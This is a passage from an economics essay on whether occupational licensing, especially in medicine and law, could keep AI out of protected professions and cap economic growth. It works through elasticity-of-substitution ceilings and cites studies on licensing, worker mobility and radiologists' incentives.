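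The findings on drivers apply poorly to physicians. Patients have a harder time than passengers judging the quality of the service, and may never learn that a doctor missed a tumour. A medical licence also requires years of training, far more than Houston required of its drivers. Because no state allows unlicensed physicians to practise, researchers have to study related occupations instead.

Some of the best evidence that licensing can save lives comes from midwifery. *The Effect of Occupational Licensing on Consumer Welfare* (Anderson and colleagues, 2016) used differences in when American states and cities began to license midwives between 1900 and 1940, and found that licensing reduced deaths among mothers. Many midwives of that period had little formal training, so a basic standard could do a lot of good.

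Research on nurse practitioners, who are nurses with advanced training, points the other way. Some states let them treat patients and prescribe without a doctor's supervision, and others do not. Kleiner and colleagues compared these rules in *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (2016) and found that stricter ones raised the price of a routine check-up for a child by 3 to 16 percent, with no sign of an improvement in infant mortality or malpractice premiums. Those measures may miss small differences in quality, since a slightly worse check-up seldom leads to a death or a lawsuit.

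The two results are compatible, because a minimum standard can save lives even if reserving the same work for the most highly trained profession mostly raises its price. If that holds for AI, there is a better case for testing a system before it treats patients than for requiring a physician to approve everything it does. Neither study can show whether it does, because a nurse practitioner has clinical training and a chatbot may fail in ways no nurse would.

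The supply of physicians gives critics of licensing another argument. Between 1980 and 2025 the American population grew by 50 percent and the number of people over 64 by 140 percent, while first-year places in traditional medical schools grew by only 34 percent, according to figures from Gottlieb and Nicholson quoted by Conversable Economist. There were 2.3 applicants for each place in 2025. The United States has 2.7 practising physicians per 1,000 people, against an OECD average of 3.8. The shortage of places is separate from licensing law, but it restricts the supply of care because the law reserves medical work for people who have completed the training.

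Pasquale and Vaheesan defend licensing on two grounds, one of which is safety. They make the usual point that patients and clients cannot fully judge the work, and add that a mistake may be disastrous even in trades where customers can judge it, as when an untrained plumber floods an apartment building. The safety argument applies with some force to AI, since it is hard for a patient to recognise a confident wrong answer about a drug.

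Pasquale and Vaheesan also defend licensing as a way to support workers' bargaining power, which they think has weakened as unions declined. They ask whether a town is better off with 100 hairdressers earning $10,000 a year than with 50 earning $20,000. The hairdressers' total pay is the same, but the example leaves out what happens to the other 50 and to customers who can no longer get an appointment. Kleiner and Soltas's estimates weaken the argument further, because they suggest that workers as a group lose from licensing. Pasquale and Vaheesan reply that higher pay attracts more diligent people, which would benefit customers in the long run. An AI system does not work harder for higher pay, so this argument supports keeping human professionals but does not show that AI would serve the public badly.

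### Technology in the licensed professions

All of this research concerns people competing with other people. A 2021 European Commission study, summarised by the OECD, offers more direct evidence on technology. It surveyed architects, engineers, lawyers and accountants in 12 EU countries about digital automation. They named cost and a lack of skills as the main barriers to adoption, and also saw regulation as an obstacle. The largest firms had automated the most, but mainly tasks common to every business, such as invoicing.

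This is weak evidence that licensing was not the main brake on automation. The survey predates ChatGPT, and it recorded what professionals believed, not the effects of regulation. Its respondents were also already in these professions, and lawyers would have little reason to complain about a rule that stops a software company from competing with them. The survey also does not separate licensing from other regulation, such as limits on who may own a law firm.

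Accountancy shows how a profession can adopt a technology that helps its own members. After the first spreadsheet program appeared in 1979, accountants could do more analysis at lower cost, and demand for their services grew. According to the OECD, the United States now has about 400,000 fewer bookkeepers and accounting clerks than in 1980, but over 600,000 more accountants. AI is a harder test of a profession's willingness to adopt new technology because it could replace accountants themselves, which the spreadsheet did not threaten to do.

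The OECD expects established professions to defend their special status in ways that may slow the adoption of new technology. It suggests that governments could relax professions' exclusive rights as AI improves, and cites taxis as a precedent. Regulators once required drivers to know the streets, but satellite navigation made that knowledge seem unnecessary. Passengers could tell that the navigation worked because the car arrived at the right address, whereas most patients have no such simple way to check a diagnosis.

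## How much protected professions can slow growth

If the professions do defend their status and the law keeps AI out of their work for decades, the effect on the whole economy's growth will depend on how much people spend on protected services and how easily they can switch to something else. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily buyers or producers can replace one good or input with another. When the elasticity is below 1, the good or input is hard to replace, so if its price rises, they buy a little less of it but spend more on it in total.

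### A worked example

Let the protected sector take a share s of all spending at the start. AI then makes the rest of the economy A times as productive, while the protected sector does not improve at all, and workers and machines stay in the sector where they began. If the elasticity is 0.5, total output rises by the factor

1 / ((1 − s)/A + s)

If the protected sector accounts for a fifth of spending and productivity rises tenfold elsewhere, output grows by a factor of 1/(0.08 + 0.2), or about 3.6. Better AI reduces the 0.08 but not the 0.2, so output can never rise more than fivefold. Doubling the productivity gain from tenfold to twentyfold raises output by only another 17 percent.

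A fivefold ceiling on output would soon end explosive growth (roughly 20 to 30 percent a year across the whole economy). At 30 percent, the economy would reach the ceiling in about six years. If it took twenty years, growth would average 8.4 percent a year, about four times the usual American rate. If the law protected half of all spending, output could at most double, which is 3.5 percent a year over twenty years. With an elasticity of 1, there is no ceiling. In that case, if a fifth of spending is protected, a tenfold gain elsewhere raises output 6.3-fold, and output keeps rising as AI improves.

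Cowen's forecast of half a point of extra growth implies a much tighter limit. Growth of 2.5 percent a year makes an economy 1.64 times as large after twenty years. The formula gives a ceiling that low only if the law protects 61 percent of spending. Cowen's list of sluggish sectors comes fairly close, at about half the economy, but the licensed professions do not.

### How hard protected services are to replace

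These results depend heavily on the elasticity. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) give the ceiling for any elasticity σ below 1 as 1/s raised to the power σ/(1 − σ). They prefer a σ of 0.3, which makes the ceilings much lower.

| Protected share of spending | Ceiling at elasticity 0.5 | Yearly growth if reached in 20 years | Ceiling at elasticity 0.3 | Yearly growth if reached in 20 years |
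|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20× | 16.2% | 3.6× | 6.6% |
| 20% | 5× | 8.4% | 2.0× | 3.5% |
| 50% | 2× | 3.5% | 1.3× | 1.5% |

Jones and Tonetti base their elasticity of 0.3 between tasks partly on studies of how easily firms replace workers with machines. Those estimates mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and they argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower still. They also note that the share of business income going to computers fell from about 4.3 percent in the late 1990s to 3.0 percent, even as computing power became enormously more plentiful. We would expect this if computers and other inputs are poor substitutes for each other. But this evidence concerns tasks inside production and does not measure how readily a patient would replace a doctor's visit with something else.

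Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, use an elasticity of 0.5 and note that published estimates range from below 1 to above it. Charles Jones, who worked on both papers, has also used a lower number. In a journal article that the Conversable Economist (2026) summarises, he calculates that replacing all cognitive labour, half of the economy's inputs, would raise GDP by 19 percent. The formula gives that result at an elasticity of 0.2. With that elasticity, a protected fifth would limit the total gain to about 50 percent, or 2 percent a year over twenty years.

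A protected fifth can end explosive growth at any of these values. It cannot by itself keep growth near 2 percent over twenty years at 0.5 or 0.3. It could at 0.2, but only if the protected professions made no progress in that time and nobody could move into them.

Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, at least 87 percent of productivity growth through 2023 would not have happened, even if machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did. This supports the idea that a legal freeze would be costly, though their scenario covers the whole private business sector and licensing covers only a fraction of it. The figure also depends on their use of OpenAI's Deep Research tool to estimate which tasks machines had taken over in each decade. If the true pace of automation was half the tool's estimate, their method cannot produce a figure.

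Their simulations of the future show how much reserving a small share of tasks for people could matter in the very long run. If machines everywhere improved as fast as they have in the computer industry and eventually did every task, incomes would become infinite before 2060. If people had to keep doing 3 percent of tasks forever, growth would eventually fall to about 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which the model assumes people get better at their work. The result in the model is the same whether a law or a technical limit keeps those tasks human, but the difference matters a great deal in practice because a legislature can repeal a law.

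Forecasts of very fast growth mostly leave out licensing laws. Epoch AI's model *GATE* (2025) includes energy limits, the cost of adding capital quickly and bottlenecks between tasks, but mentions labour-market regulation only as something a later version could study. In the most extreme scenario that Korinek and colleagues consider, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and growth reaches 15 percent a year. They say they leave out political economy. Laws that kept AI from a large part of that work would make the scenario much harder to reach on time.

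### How large the protected sector is

Between a fifth and a quarter of American workers need a licence, but using that figure for s would be a mistake, partly because s measures spending and the licensing figures count workers.

Many licensed jobs are physical. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people will probably do for several more decades, including rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten classroom. Electricians and kindergarten teachers often need licences, but Jones and Tonetti chose these examples because the work is hard for machines. Repealing the licences would not let AI do the work, so spending on it does not belong in s.

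AI can also already be used for much of the work in licensed fields, such as hospital billing and drafting documents that lawyers sign, so the worked example was too pessimistic in assuming that protected professionals gain nothing from it. Suppose they all gained as much as a lawyer who finishes a ten-hour matter in three hours. A tenfold improvement elsewhere would then multiply output by 7.1 instead of 3.6, and the ceiling would rise from 5 to about 17.

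Both points make s smaller than the licensed share of workers, though nobody seems to have measured by how much. Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026) made the nearest attempt in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*. They split the tasks of nearly 900 occupations into 99,157 pieces and had three language models estimate how much time AI could save on each piece and whether AI could complete it without a person. The models answered each question twice, first considering only the technology and then also considering economic, regulatory and organisational constraints, and the economists kept the more cautious answer.

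On a 100-point scale, the average occupation's exposure to AI rose from 12 before generative AI to 45 with AI agents. The occupations with the largest increases include medical transcriptionists, whose field is heavily licensed but whose own work AI can take over. Roofers and dishwashers had some of the smallest increases.

The study does not isolate licensing. It treats a rule against unlicensed practice as one constraint among several, alongside a hospital's budget and habits. The models also rated whether people keep an advantage in a piece of work, but a single question covered legal authority, physical presence, trust and expert judgement. A low score for a surgeon could come from any of these. The scores also measure shares of working time, so they would still need to be converted into shares of spending.

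### Displaced workers and licensed jobs

Licensing can also slow growth by keeping people out. The worked example assumed that workers stayed in their sectors, but if AI does most of the work elsewhere, many of them would be more useful in the protected sector. Suppose they could move freely, all workers earned the same and labour were the only input. With a protected fifth, an elasticity of 0.5 and a tenfold gain elsewhere, the protected sector's share of workers would rise from 20 to 44 percent, and output would rise 4.9 times instead of 3.6. However large the gain elsewhere, output could rise at most 25 times, instead of 5. A large part of the lost growth therefore comes from restricting who can enter the professions, and a state could ease those restrictions without allowing AI to practise.

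There is decent evidence that licensing keeps workers out of occupations. *Occupational Licensing and Occupational Mobility*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, uses survey data from 2015 to 2022 and finds that licensing lowers a worker's chance of entering an occupation by 2.2 percentage points, or 24 percent, but has no significant effect on the chance of leaving one.

The link to automation is less certain. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours deregulation, writes that looser licensing can offset more than 90 percent of the harm automation does to workers' chances of moving up the income ladder. The claim probably comes from a working paper by Vincent Geloso, Pradyot Sharma and Alicia Plemmons. Geloso gives a lower figure, 49 to 85 percent, in *Regulatory Burden Falls Hardest on the Poor*. The two figures may come from different versions of the paper.

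The three economists studied about 600 American commuting zones, areas where people both live and work. They compared how far children born in the 1980s rose above or fell below their parents' place in the income distribution, how exposed each zone was to industrial robots, and how strictly its state licensed occupations. Robots reduced mobility less in states with lighter licensing. Geloso's explanation is that displaced factory workers in those states could more easily take jobs similar to the ones they had lost.

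R Street admits that the study concerns robots but argues that the mechanism is the same for AI. That may be true, but AI will displace more office workers than factory workers, and they would want different jobs. A laid-off factory worker might become a barber after some months of training, while an office worker who wants to become a nurse needs years of training, most of which would be necessary even without the licence. The study also measures mobility between generations, not output, and states with light licensing may differ from the others in ways that helped their workers.

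Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario gives some idea of how many people might need to change occupations. In it, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed in 2030, while wages in all other occupations are 34 percent higher than they would have been without AI. Workers in their model switch occupations slowly, but the model does not separate licensing from other obstacles to switching. GATE models only two cases, one in which displaced workers move smoothly to the remaining tasks and one in which they leave the labour force for good. A worker who needs two years to earn a licence would fall somewhere between these two cases.

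### Bottlenecks that repeal would leave in place

Even if the states abolished every licence, other things would still hold AI back. Suppose that 40 percent of spending goes to work AI cannot do for physical or other reasons, and that licensing blocks another 10 percent. At an elasticity of 0.5, output can double with the licensing laws and grow to 2.5 times its current level without them. Over twenty years, that means annual growth of 3.5 percent with the laws and 4.7 percent without them. The loss is large, but repeal would not make growth explosive. Jones (2026) argues more generally in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth accelerates only once machines have taken over the vast majority of these weak links.

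Even if chatbots could practise law, the other two bottlenecks that Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan name would remain. One is that litigation is a contest, so if both sides can draft motions cheaply, each may file more of them. The other is that a human judge still has to decide the case.

Slow adoption of AI in health care may instead result from how insurers pay doctors. Fooken, Kalay and Uyanik (2026), in *When Better Artificial Intelligence Widens the Adoption Gap in Health Care*, model doctors who earn a fee for each review, such as reading an X-ray and writing the report. A practice might make $50 on each report. AI that helps with the measurements saves it $25 without changing the fee, so the practice wants the AI. If better AI writes the report itself, the practice loses the $50 and opposes the technology, even if it keeps the $25. Doctors with influence over the rules would therefore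 support AI at first and resist it once it could replace them.

This is theory, but some cases fit it. In 2020 the professional bodies for American radiologists told the FDA that they supported AI that assists radiologists but opposed AI that reads scans without a physician's confirmation. They cited uncertain performance, which is a good reason in its own right, and Fooken and colleagues do not claim to know the motive. Their account differs from the licensing argument in what it recommends, since a doctor on a salary, as in Danish public hospitals, loses no fee when a machine reads the scan. But it is not a complete alternative, because a licensing rule that requires a doctor's review can be what protects the fee.

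AI use also varies widely among unlicensed jobs. In survey data used by Dominski and colleagues, 43 percent of web developers and 44 percent of a mixed group of office support workers say they use generative AI at work, compared with 79 percent of software developers. The first two groups are both among the ten occupations where AI's capabilities grew most. These differences suggest that employers' policies and workers' habits also affect adoption, and they would in medicine and law too.

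### Cheaper goods, better AI and pressure on the law

Coey objects to the focus on growth rates, using the example of an economy that makes only houses and computer code. AI keeps improving the code but never the houses, and code eventually becomes so cheap that further improvements no longer affect the growth figures.

The ceiling in the worked example still holds, though the objection is right about some goods. Coey concedes in a footnote that total growth over time tracks welfare if people divide their spending in the same way at every level of income. The formula assumes they do, so its fivefold limit applies to living standards as well as measured output. Living standards could rise past that limit only if people's tastes changed as they got richer or the statistics missed the value of new goods. Both are plausible, especially the second.

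His other point, that substitutes improve, weakens the case for slow growth more. Recordings now let millions of people hear a string quartet for almost nothing. A chatbot that answers medical questions may make part of a doctor's work as widely and cheaply available, without holding a licence. This would raise the elasticity of substitution, and if it reached 1, the ceiling on growth would disappear.

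Critics, including the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, often say that forecasts like Cowen's underrate what very capable AI could do. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, partly because it expects automation to come sooner than Jones does. The fastest path in Jones's talks reaches 13 percent by then. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) adds that firms would have strong incentives to aim their research at the remaining bottlenecks, whereas Jones and Tonetti assume that new ideas help with all tasks in a fixed pattern.

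This criticism is fair when the remaining bottlenecks are technical, but it is weaker when they are legal. If only a physician may prescribe, improving prescribing software does not make it lawful for the software to prescribe. Until the law changes, capable AI can only help physicians work faster or offer patients alternatives.

Waiting would become very expensive. In the worked example with a fifth of the economy protected and a tenfold gain elsewhere, the protected sector's share of spending rises from 20 to 71 percent, and its prices rise nearly thirteenfold relative to the average. Voters seem unlikely to put up with this for long. Utah relaxed its prescribing rules for a much smaller benefit, quicker refills.

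But incumbents would also resist more. In the model of Fooken and colleagues, once AI threatens doctors' fees, each improvement in AI makes doctors oppose it more strongly and increases the benefit that patients miss in the next case.
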